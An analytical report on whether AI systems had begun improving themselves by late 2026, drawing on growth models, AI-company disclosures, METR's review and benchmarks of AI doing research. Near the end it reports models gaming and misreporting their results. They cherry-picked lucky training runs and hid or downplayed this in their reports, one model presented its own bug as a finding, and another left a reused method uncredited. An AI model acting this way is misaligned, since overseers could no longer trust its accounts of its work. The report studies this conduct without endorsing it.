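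Their figure for $\lambda$ is also surprisingly high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the rate of progress, whereas in Tadepalli's model $\lambda$ can't exceed 1. Keeping the same $r$ but setting $\lambda$ to 1 delays the tenfold speed-up to about 23 months.

These calculations assume that AI does all the research. Tadepalli instead models AI taking over research tasks gradually, without ever automating all of them. An explosion then happens only if AI becomes efficient fast enough to keep expanding the automated workforce, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks fast enough that those tasks don't hold up the rest. Both conditions hold in 49% of the simulated cases. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a 49% chance of an explosion, because the inputs are too rough. But the model shows that a directed loop could in principle accelerate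 without ever becoming fully closed.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. By their figures, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score for AI models. For the next doubling to come as quickly, the same 4.5 points must roughly double AI research productivity, which requires a gain of about 15% per point. They roughly estimate that the gain since coding agents appeared has been 9% per point, so 4.5 points would raise productivity by about half. They conclude that AI progress is not yet in a self-sustaining acceleration, but that the gain per point has been growing.

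### "100x productivity"

Ba's other number is easier to test. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, gives the overall effect of speeding up part of a job. If a share $p$ of the work goes $s$ times as fast and the rest stays the same, then

$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If AI speeds up 90% of the work a hundredfold, the whole job gets only about 9.2 times as fast, and at 99% it gets about 50 times as fast. For the whole job to get 100 times as fast, AI would have to speed up every part of it a hundredfold, including deciding what to work on and waiting for experiments to finish. In the 90% case, a researcher who used to spend one hour in ten on the part AI can't speed up would now spend about eleven hours in twelve on it.

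Amdahl's law sets a strict limit because it assumes that every project needs the same mix of tasks as before, but researchers might change the mix. Ball imagines a brilliant scientist with an army of automated junior researchers, who could test ideas that nobody would otherwise have time for. The additional experiments could partly make up for scarce human judgment.

Tadepalli's model allows for this. If AI can do a share $\alpha$ of the tasks and AI labor is unlimited, the most that research output can rise is

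$$(1-\alpha)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

where $\sigma$ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At $\sigma = 0$ nothing makes up for anything, and automating 90% of tasks raises output at most tenfold, which is Amdahl's limit. At Tadepalli's preferred value of 0.61, the limit is about 370-fold. Ba's number is therefore possible even if people keep a tenth of the work. But the preferred value comes from a model of AI's effect on the whole economy, Tadepalli's range runs all the way down to zero, and no company has unlimited AI labor.

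A hundredfold increase in output per researcher need not make progress a hundred times faster. Ball starts from a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a laboratory's software gets roughly four times as efficient each year. Ball thinks ten times as many researchers would be unlikely to speed this up tenfold. They might only double the rate of improvement, or raise it by 20% if the human researchers were already finding most of the worthwhile gains.

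### Harder ideas and scarce computing power

The growth model already includes, as $\beta$, an objection skeptics often raise, which is that good ideas run out. In computer hardware, farming and drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers. AI has used up some easy gains too. For instance, developers can remove duplicate text from their training data only once. The estimates of $r$ show how this effect has balanced against rising effort so far. The objection is decisive only if ideas start getting harder to find much faster than they used to, which is possible.

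The shortage of computing power is a more serious problem for the theory. AI researchers need chips to test their ideas as well as to think. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into experiments and other work outside the final training of its models. If a company suddenly had a million AI researchers and no new chips, most of them might have to wait to run their experiments.

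How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated this in two ways and got opposite answers. In its basic model, thinking and computing are strong substitutes, so more thinking could make up for fewer experiments and the loop could keep accelerating. The second model accounts for frontier experiments needing more computing as AI models get bigger. There, thinking and computing are strong complements, so extra researchers would add little without extra chips. The data were too limited to show which model is right.

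Ho and Whitfill consider an intermediate case, in which progress depends modestly on experiments. They estimate that computing makes up about two-thirds of the input to AI research. With the stock of chips fixed, only the remaining third can grow, so the effective returns are a third of $r$. Even their highest estimate, 1.89, falls to 0.63, which means that progress would fizzle out under all of their estimates instead of exploding.

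Forethought replies that better algorithms let each experiment use less compute, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. This helps if small experiments are informative. But if experiments have to grow with the largest training runs, the gain disappears, because the same algorithms also increase the effective size of those runs. Chan and colleagues accept this point but note that researchers can already predict much about large models from very small ones, and that AI might learn to do it better. They call the evidence mixed, which seems fair.

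In practice, the number of chips isn't fixed. Ball expected the leading laboratories to start using huge new data centers during 2026. More chips make rapid progress within Ba's twelve months more likely, but they also make it harder to tell how much of that progress comes from AI improving AI.

Time is a separate constraint, because a large training run can take three months or more. A company that started from scratch with each generation could fit at most four into Ba's window. Repeatedly improving one model after its initial training could be faster and would still count as a loop, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far that approach can go.

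### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, accepts that AI is improving AI but doubts that the process will take off. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) argues that a takeoff depends on three assumptions: models can keep improving themselves, each round brings bigger gains than the last, and the process loses no efficiency. He expects all three to fail because of friction, so that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

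Lambert's main complaint is that AI automates too narrow a part of research. Agents are good at improving a single score, such as a model's error on a test set, but the best researchers make many ideas work together without making anything else worse. As a doctoral student between 2017 and 2022, Lambert saw great excitement about software that would design neural networks automatically, but the software never changed his job.

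Cunningham and colleagues describe a mechanism that supports his view. If two processes each account for half the computing a model requires, and AI can improve only one of them, it can cut the total by at most half. Progress is fast at first, then stalls until somebody improves the other process. Some components also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast.

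Lambert also doubts that a company can make good use of thousands of agents at once. A researcher gains a lot from three or four, but few people could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks every day. Copies of the same model also tend to come up with similar ideas. Ho and Whitfill share part of this concern. They note that the Jones model sets no hard limit on how much research can happen in parallel, although even infinitely many first-rate researchers could not finish the job in five minutes.

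Finally, Lambert argues that people will keep deciding which projects get the expensive computing. He admits that this is not a large source of friction, though probably the one companies would be most reluctant to remove.

The usual reply is that Lambert describes today's agents, while theories of an explosion concern AI that is better than people at the whole job. A reader made this point in an Interconnects comment on an earlier essay of his. An AI that could run a research program would also choose the tasks, so a person would no longer have to supervise 400 agents. This answers the point about supervision well, but it is a weaker answer to the one about similar ideas, because an AI manager built on the same model might well have the same blind spots as its workers.

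Ba and Lambert disagree less than they seem to. Lambert wrote that "the models are performing self-improvement", and he predicted that AI would soon automate basic model research. He does reject a rapid takeoff, but Ba's sentence does not mention one. Both would be right if a directed loop started by February 2027 and then gave steady but unspectacular gains.

Early results from such a loop would not show whether Lambert is right about the long run. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, argues that improvement over a few generations does not imply lasting acceleration, partly because checking each new system may take more resources than checking the last. Disappointing results would be equally hard to interpret. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* predicts diminishing returns from AI agents for as long as they cannot do all of AI R&D, even if a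 later model that could do it all would set off an explosion.

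## What AI companies report about AI building AI

Whether recursive self-improvement has started depends on how much of a laboratory's research is already done by AI, which only the laboratories can observe directly. In public statements in 2026, OpenAI and xAI mostly described what their models could do, while Anthropic published numbers, including an estimate that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D by August.

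### OpenAI and xAI in early 2026

OpenAI announced GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026, five days before Ba's post. The company said the model was "instrumental in creating itself". Its staff had used early versions to debug the training run, manage the model's deployment and interpret test results. The model assisted a human team, and OpenAI did not quantify how much it helped.

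The statement describes only the first round of a loop, in which an unfinished model helped people finish it. In a second round, GPT-5.3-Codex would have to help build a better model. That probably happened soon afterward, since OpenAI's engineers had good reason to keep using GPT-5.3-Codex. Ba very likely knew of the announcement, because xAI was trying to compete with Codex. If he still thought the loops were yet to come, he presumably meant something more than OpenAI had just described.

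*The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*, a March issue of the AI newsletter Transformer, reports that OpenAI's best-performing model solved only 8% of the tasks in a test built from research and engineering bottlenecks the company had run into. These problems had held up OpenAI's own staff, so a model that fails most of them could still be useful for other work, but a laboratory without human researchers would need AI that can solve them.

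Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger was already calling recursive self-improvement "a present phenomenon", at least "in the broadest sense", according to a TIME article quoted by Transformer. TIME also reported that Claude wrote 70% to 90% of the code used in developing Anthropic's future models.

In March, the month after Ba left, Musk said of Grok that "every successive model is built by the one before it". According to the Associated Press, he added that xAI had not fully automated the process, but might do so by the end of 2026 and "not later" than 2027. He gave no figures for how much of the work Grok did or how much people still did.

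Ba had reported to Musk until February, so the way Musk uses the term may help explain what Ba meant. If Ba, like Musk, thought of self-improvement as a gradual process already under way, the loops he predicted were arguably already live when he made the forecast. If he meant the full automation that Musk expected, his deadline falls six weeks after the earlier of Musk's dates and almost eleven months before the later one.

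Readers have reason to discount Musk's dates. He gave them the same month he admitted that xAI "was not built right", and while he was preparing to sell shares in the combined company. Transformer also noted reports that leadership changes had stalled Macrohard, xAI's planned AI-run software company. SpaceXAI, as the company is now called, does not appear to have announced full automation by early December.

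### Anthropic's June figures

Much better evidence arrived in early June with Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and the company's cofounder Jack Clark. It combined internal records, a staff poll and tests of successive models. These are its main results:

| Measure | Result | Who or what judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Code added to Anthropic's codebase, May 2026 | Claude wrote more than 80%, up from a few percent before February 2025 | Automatic attribution of lines |
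| Code added per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times the 2024 level | Count of lines |
| Output of research staff, March 2026 | Median estimate of 4 times what they would produce without AI | 130 employees, about themselves |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks, May 2026 | 76%, up 50 points in six months | Claude |
| Making a small model's training code run faster, April 2026 | About 52-fold, up from about 3-fold in May 2025 | Timed runs |
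| Choosing the next step where a researcher had taken a detour, April 2026 | Better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% in November 2025 | Claude |

The share in the first row is probably fair as a count of lines. Anthropic left out scripts and experimental code, which its leaders estimate would have raised the share to 90% or more. Some of the lines it could not attribute to Claude also came from other automatic tools. But the share only measures who typed the code, so it leaves out the work of an engineer who decides what a program should do, has Claude write it and checks the result.

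Anthropic called the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluator METR, discussed why in a post on the LessWrong forum, giving a personal view that some colleagues reject. A comment on the post gave a simplified example. If coding takes half of an engineer's time, and every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding would only double the number of finished projects and the amount of code. With fixed proportions, code could rise eightfold only if coding had previously taken at least seven-eighths of everyone's time. More likely, engineers now produce a lot of code that they would once have done without.

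One of Anthropic's examples fits this explanation. In April Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of software errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would hardly have assigned someone to them for that long, so they added to what the company got done without saving it four years of work.

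The poll partly avoids this problem, because its questions covered the kinds of projects that staff would have worked on anyway. But people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up, which Anthropic acknowledged, and it thought the true figure for March was somewhat below four. In May, METR (2026) had been harsher about an earlier survey, which Anthropic cited in its February risk report. METR objected to the sample size and to how Anthropic framed the questions, and concluded that the results gave little evidence about the overall level of risk.

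The speed test is more objective because it measures how fast a program runs. Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing the correctness checks. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up, so a 52-fold speed-up is far beyond what people normally manage. This doesn't mean Anthropic trains its own models 52 times as fast, because the starting code left a lot of room for improvement and people had already chosen the goal and how to measure success.

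Judgment is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, all from real work sessions between January and March. It showed several models the session up to that point and had them propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared each proposal with what the researcher had done. It rated the proposal from Claude Mythos Preview, the best-scoring model, above the researcher's choice 64% of the time.

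Because Anthropic had deliberately chosen moments when people did badly, winning most of them does not make Claude a better judge than its researchers. On a second set of 127 moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20% of the time. If that 20% also applied to Mythos Preview, and every decision were of one kind or the other, Claude would win at least half of all decisions only if researchers went wrong in about 68% of them:

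$$0.64q + 0.20(1-q) = 0.5 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx 0.68$$

Good researchers probably don't go wrong that often. The improvement from 51% to 64% in five months is more impressive than the 64% itself, although both figures come from a Claude model's judgments.

### What people still did in June

In June, Anthropic's staff still chose the problems, decided which results to trust and judged when an approach had reached a dead end. In an April experiment on AI safety, Claude agents designed every test, but people had picked the question and written the scoring rules. Staff also reviewed code, but Claude wrote so much of it that human review had become a bottleneck. A Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change as well. Anthropic calculated that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the claude.ai website.

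Anthropic anticipated the objection that people still do the most important part of the research, choosing which problems to work on. It replied that AI seldom advances through brilliant ideas, and that most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. Even if Claude never learns to choose good problems, Anthropic argued, a researcher who only sets directions can steer far more work than before. It concluded that a conservative reading of its evidence "still implies compounding acceleration".

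The argument is persuasive about the amount of work, but its conclusion goes too far. Whether progress compounds also depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much computing power experiments need, and the June figures measure neither. Researchers could get four times as much done every year while the models kept improving at the same pace.

Anthropic considered three possible futures: progress stalls, AI does most of the development work while people set directions and judge results, or AI systems build their own successors. Anthropic thought it was probably heading for the second, which is close to the directed reading of Ba's forecast. It wrote of full recursive self-improvement that "we are not there yet".

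### OpenAI's research intern

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had set two dates for automating research. He expected "AI research interns that can meaningfully accelerate our researchers" by September 2026 and a "fully automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

OpenAI announced in September that it had built its research intern. The company uses the term for a system that works on clearly specified research problems under human direction, the Associated Press reported. People therefore still decide which problems are worth working on and define them clearly. Some of these problems are "tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days".

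Pachocki's target was about how much an intern would help, while the September definition was about which tasks it could do. An intern could complete a three-day task and barely speed up the laboratory, for instance if someone had to spend two days specifying the task and checking the answer, or if a shortage of chips was the main delay. OpenAI may well have met the original target too, but the definition alone does not establish that or show how much of OpenAI's research consists of suitable tasks.

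OpenAI kept its goal of an automated researcher by March 2028, about 13 months after the end of Ba's twelve-month forecast. So it was not planning to achieve recursive self-improvement within that period, though companies sometimes beat their targets. OpenAI also said in its announcement that rapid recursive self-improvement was not "necessarily an outcome we should pursue", and that whether to pursue it should depend on keeping human control and on informed democratic choices.

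### What it means that Claude leads 26% of the work

On 17 September Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI R&D and promised to update this and other measures regularly, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). This share, the figure most directly relevant to Ba's forecast, had been below 1% in February, the month of his post.

The number comes from a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI, which had divided the work of an AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far it thought current AI could automate it. Epoch AI called the list a "best first attempt". AI plays no part at level 0, assists or collaborates at the levels above that, leads at level 4, and works with complete autonomy at level 5. Leading means that Claude can complete most of a task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" while people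 supervise.

For example, a researcher might ask Claude to find out why a training run has become unstable. If Claude reads the logs, thinks of possible causes, tests them and comes back with a fix, it has led the task. If the researcher decides what to test at each stage and Claude runs the tests, they have collaborated, even if Claude writes all the code.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure, explains how Anthropic applied the scale:

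1. It sampled July's internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, and drew up a list of about 15,000 tasks involved in developing models.
2. It sorted these into a tree of 542 headings, of which 378 were the narrowest categories of task.
3. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed.
4. A separate Claude model assigned the levels.

By August, Claude was leading 26% of the work that Anthropic measured and collaborating with people on at least 64%. It only assisted or played no part in the remaining work, which was less than 10% of the total. None of the work had reached full autonomy.

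The 26% is much lower than the 80% of code that Claude wrote in May, but the two figures are compatible. Most of the code belongs to tasks on which a person makes the important decisions, so Claude can write nearly all of it and lead only a quarter of the work. The share of work Claude leads could also exceed the share of code it writes, because finding the cause of a crash may take a long chain of independent work and end in a one-line change or no new code.

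It is also a mistake to read the 26% as a speed-up. Suppose that the tasks Claude leads used to take 26% of the staff's time and now take none, while everything else takes as long as before. The whole job would get

$$\frac{1}{1-0.26} \approx 1.35$$

times as fast. But Claude also helps with the rest. If it made the led tasks ten times as fast and the 64% of collaborative work twice as fast, the overall speed-up would be about 2.2. And if researchers spent the time they saved waiting for experiments to finish, the laboratory might hardly speed up at all. All of these cases are consistent with a share of 26%.

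Even as a share of work, the figure has several weaknesses. The quarter of tasks that Claude leads may account for less than a quarter of the staff's time, because AI usually masters short tasks first. Written records may also miss some of what people contribute, since a researcher can abandon a bad idea over lunch without mentioning it in Slack. Claude also investigated and graded its own contribution. If it tends to overrate itself, having a second Claude model check the work may not correct this.

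The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months may also exaggerate how much changed. The share counts only tasks that have passed a threshold. If many were just below it in February, a moderate improvement in the models could have moved a large number of them past it. Still, a quarter of a leading laboratory's work is a lot to hand over in half a year, even if the true share is somewhat lower.

Anthropic also published figures on the supervision of its agents, and software appears to do most of that work. In August the agents made more than a billion decisions, and an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or a little over 20,000. Another system reviews what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 go to people. Researchers also check the results of the tasks they assign, but people can't be following most of what the agents do.

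### Commercial and political interests

All three companies gain from appearing to be close to self-improving AI. OpenAI made its claim about GPT-5.3-Codex while launching a product for programmers, and Anthropic sells Claude Code to the same customers. An agent seems more worth paying for if it can help build the next frontier model. Musk was preparing a stock offering.

Anthropic's figures also support its political position, since the case for slowing down is stronger if AI is already taking over the work. When it published the June report, Anthropic was planning to talk to lawmakers about recursive self-improvement, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). By September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for a coordinated slowdown, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*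 presented the 26% as information the public needed for that debate. Critics can reasonably suspect Anthropic of choosing dramatic numbers, but its data may equally be the reason it is calling for a slowdown.

In other circumstances a company may prefer a low number. Anthropic's risk reports assess whether its models have become dangerous, so a large speed-up is bad news there. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up in research from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less confident in the private version, where its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

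Readers know about the private version because Anthropic showed it to METR. METR calculated from one of the report's leading indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was a defensible summary of an estimate just below two, but it sounded more reassuring than the evidence was.

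METR's broader investigation is the best outside check on any of the companies. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks roughly twice as fast as before. The public has to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help its competitors, which is believable, but the same reason would apply to almost any good evidence of a working self-improvement loop.

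Outsiders rarely get even this much information. Perrigo (2026) covered another report on self-improving AI for TIME on 14 October in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, and the magazine presented it as "a rare look" at how companies that warn of the danger are working to bring it about. After OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss in November, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and remarked that laboratories rarely share such data. These records track how good the models are but don't show who did the work of improving them.

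Company figures are most useful for tracking one measure at one company over time. Anthropic's index should be able to show whether Claude leads more of the work in February 2027 than it did in August 2026, even if both figures are somewhat too high. It can't rank Anthropic against OpenAI or SpaceXAI, which have not published equivalent numbers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that no single metric captures the process perfectly and recommends tracking several together, including how researchers divide their time. Such time records would help show whether people have stopped doing the tasks that Claude is said to lead. Anthropic also plans to have independent evaluators monitor its measures from inside the company, which would address some doubts about Claude grading itself.

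### Which reading the records meet

If Ba's forecast means people and AI working together to build better AI, the companies' records easily meet it. At Anthropic, Claude leads or collaborates with people on most of the work of building new models, and each new Claude has been better at that work than the last. OpenAI's statement about GPT-5.3-Codex suggests that OpenAI had reached this point, or was close to it, before Ba posted.

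They do not yet meet the directed reading, which requires AI to lead more than half of the work. Anthropic's 26% is about half of that, and Claude's share of the work may be smaller if it leads mainly short tasks. If the share rises by another 25 points in the six months after August, it will reach about 51% in February 2027, about when the forecast expires. But that projection rests on only two data points, and the remaining tasks may be harder to hand over. The February figure may also come out after the forecast expires, since Anthropic did not publish its August figures until mid-September.

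No company claims to have met the closed reading. Anthropic found no fully autonomous work in its August measurements, OpenAI is aiming for 2028, and Musk said in March that xAI still needed people. METR's evidence from inside Anthropic is consistent with this. According to Globaia, a website that summarizes METR's assessment, the speed-up comes mainly from AI helping researchers, and AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though the researchers METR interviewed did describe "signs of life".

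## Experiments in which AI systems do AI research

Outsiders can't inspect most of the work behind the companies' figures, but they can give an AI system and a human expert the same research problem and compare the results. Most experiments of this kind test only part of a researcher's job. A researcher who wants a chatbot to make fewer arithmetic mistakes might go through six steps:

1. Choose a question: would it help to put worked solutions in the training data?
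2. Design an experiment: train two small models that differ only in whether they see worked solutions.
3. Write the code.
4. Run it, which may tie up expensive chips for hours or weeks.
5. Judge the result: is the difference between the two models bigger than chance would produce?
6. Decide what comes next: a larger trial, a variation or a different idea.

Then the cycle starts again. Mistakes in judging a result are especially expensive, because later experiments may build on them.

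Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in May, so there is little doubt that AI can do much of the coding. It is less clear how well AI handles the steps that need judgment, or "taste," as researchers often call it.

Few experiments test how well AI systems choose research questions. Anthropic has built a benchmark called TASTE, in which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research and experienced safety researchers rated them. In each of its 92 pairs of proposals, one is marked as better. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with these choices 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. So experts often disagree about which project is worth doing, and their preferences may not match how the research would turn out.

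### TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design experiments, judge the results and decide what to try next. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the questions themselves and gave the coding to a separate agent, so that a model couldn't make up for poor judgment with good programming.

The model under test describes an experiment in words. The coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the program, runs it on a single Nvidia H100 chip and reports back. The model then proposes another experiment, and the process repeats until the model has used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed. The model receives its solutions' scores on one set of data, but its final result comes from a second, hidden set.

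Jaffe and Sherburn keep their eight tasks secret so nobody can train a model on them. The tasks involve text and images, and include selecting training data, training small language models and making models resist adversarial prompts. An example task that they published but did not use shows the kind of decision involved. The researcher has about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages and must select 500 million for training a small model. The score is the model's average error, with every language counting equally. But the pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu, so giving Zulu an equal share would mean repeating all of it four or five times. A researcher with good taste would guess correctly whether that is worth doing, or find a way to test it with little compute.

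For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and paid each to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same coding agent and budgets as the models, but without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. The best attempt on each task became the human baseline.

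The main measure is how much chip time a model needs compared with that baseline. Suppose the expert finishes with a score of 0.80 after 40 hours, and the model passes 0.80 after 16. The model's compute multiplier on that task is

$$\frac{40}{16} = 2.5$$

Now suppose that on another task the model finishes at 0.60, a score the expert had passed after 10 hours. This time the multiplier is $10/40 = 0.25$. Jaffe and Sherburn combine results with a geometric mean, which here gives

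$$\sqrt{2.5 \times 0.25} \approx 0.79$$

so the model is somewhat less efficient than the expert overall. An ordinary average would have given 1.375 and made it look better than the expert, even though it lost by a factor of four and won by only two and a half.

Very old and very new models are compared with the human experts less directly. Fable 5.1, for instance, is measured against an earlier Claude model, Opus 5.0, and the result is then converted into human terms. With a direct comparison, a model that far surpassed the experts would get no credit for anything it did after passing their final score.

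Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3. The 95% range runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so it very probably beat the experts, but the size of its lead is uncertain. Fable 5.1 scored about 1.7, with a range that includes a tie with the experts, and Opus 4.8 scored 0.84. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 0.03. Since December 2025 the multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that. Jaffe and Sherburn trust this trend more than the figure for any one model, because the results vary greatly from task to task.

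The models' final scores, measured relative to the experts', have risen more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months since 2023 with no significant change of pace. Both trends can be right because progress on a research problem usually slows down. Suppose an expert reaches 0.78 after 20 hours and 0.80 after 40. A model that is always 0.02 ahead reaches 0.80 after 20 hours, so it counts as twice as efficient, but its score after 40 hours is 0.82, only 2.5% higher than the expert's. A laboratory that is short of chips would still value the time saved, but the three-month doubling does not mean that models are finding solutions twice as good every three months.

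Models are also much cheaper than human experts. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the coding agent and the chip, while a run with a human expert cost $9,123. Spending more on the models would probably make them better. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think longer between experiments, its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, though the range of estimates included no gain.

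### What the models did badly

The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was more than random variation. The strongest human researchers began by repeating the same experiment to measure how much the score varied, and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment and seldom abandoned an idea midway. It also packed several training runs into one experiment, while people usually changed one thing at a time.

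The models did not invent anything either. Jaffe and Sherburn used another Claude model to check 540 of the models' submitted solutions against the published literature. Some followed a known recipe, some combined known methods, and a few changed a method's structure, but none contained a new structural component. About 1,600 of the experiments behind the most successful runs contained none either.

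The human submissions contained no inventions either. About 72% of them combined existing methods, 20% followed a known recipe and 8% modified one. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for a new idea to produce results, so these tasks can't show whether people are better than AI systems at coming up with new ideas.

TasteVal also makes results easier to judge than usual, because every task comes with a quick and reliable score. Researchers at a frontier laboratory often have to work out for themselves how to measure progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. Neither drop is statistically significant with so few tasks, and the comparison is unfair to the models because the experts had worked with the score visible. Still, a system that depends on a clear score would be less useful for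 the vaguer parts of research.

A separate test measured how well models could predict an experiment's result before anyone ran it. Accurate predictions can save chip time because researchers can skip experiments whose results they already know. Models have closed about half the gap between a crude guess that the score will not change and the best prediction that random variation allows. On the current trend, they would not close 90% of it until October 2030, which is slow compared with a doubling every three months.

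### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Models did much worse when Epoch AI gave them the work of its own staff. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that all six models tested fell short on every task of the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch AI's general capabilities index.

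Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, described an earlier round in October. Six models each received 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model was given about as much background as a new employee would get, a workspace, and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help. The leading models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and fell short when they had to design informative experiments or interpret results.

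The leaders in that round, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met an average of 65% of the requirements Epoch AI would use to judge a person's work, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back their work on every task (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was evaluating too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do.

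An employer might well have corrected that mistake in five minutes, but someone would have had to notice it first. Epoch AI dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that job.

### How both results can hold

Opus 5.5 can beat experts on TasteVal while the best models fail every task at Epoch AI because the two tests set different standards. A model wins on TasteVal by scoring higher than a person, even if its work is untidy, whereas good work fails at Epoch AI if it contains one serious error. A model can therefore do well on average and still usually fail. If it met each of ten independent requirements 90% of the time, it would meet all ten only about a third of the time.

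They also give models very different amounts of feedback. A model on TasteVal can try something, check the score and try again for up to 40 hours of chip time. A model at Epoch AI makes one attempt, with no score to show that a chart is cluttered or that a finding is really a bug. Hiding the score roughly halved the models' efficiency on TasteVal, which suggests that feedback accounts for part of the difference.

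The tasks also differ. Much of Epoch AI's work is explaining things to readers, which matters less for building the next model. The research-design tasks are more relevant, and in both tests models had trouble telling a real finding from an accident. Fable 5.1 seldom checked its results for random variation on TasteVal, and GPT-6 Astra mistook its own error for a discovery at Epoch AI.

TasteVal is the better guide to how much AI can speed up work on a problem that people have already defined and can score, and it is encouraging for the directed reading of Ba's forecast, in which people set the tasks. Epoch AI's test better shows whether AI could do the work unsupervised, and its results are a more serious problem for the closed reading.

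### From an idea to a working method

Another Epoch AI experiment, InnovationEval, comes closer to what a laboratory needs, because the AI has to find a new way of training models and make it work. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each. The models had to improve on a strong existing method for refining a model after its initial training. Human researchers had recently done this with a technique called SDPO, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither AI model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

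On a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human researchers' gain, mostly by adapting existing methods. Its method also slowed training, and Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after accounting for the slowdown. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

Both models made their results look better than they were. They repeated almost identical training runs and kept the lucky ones, and Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that it was doing so "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5's report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. On TasteVal, an automatic auditor found no rule-breaking in the final submissions of the newest models. Jaffe and Sherburn think this is partly because they designed the tasks and instructions carefully to prevent it. A laboratory doing open-ended research can't always take such precautions, so people would have to check the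 AI's claims, which would use up some of the time the AI saves.

SDPO was probably in the newer models' training data, but they still did not match it. GPT-6 Astra scored best by partly rebuilding the method from memory, without mentioning its source. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several bad results. So the idea was hard to carry out as well as to think of.

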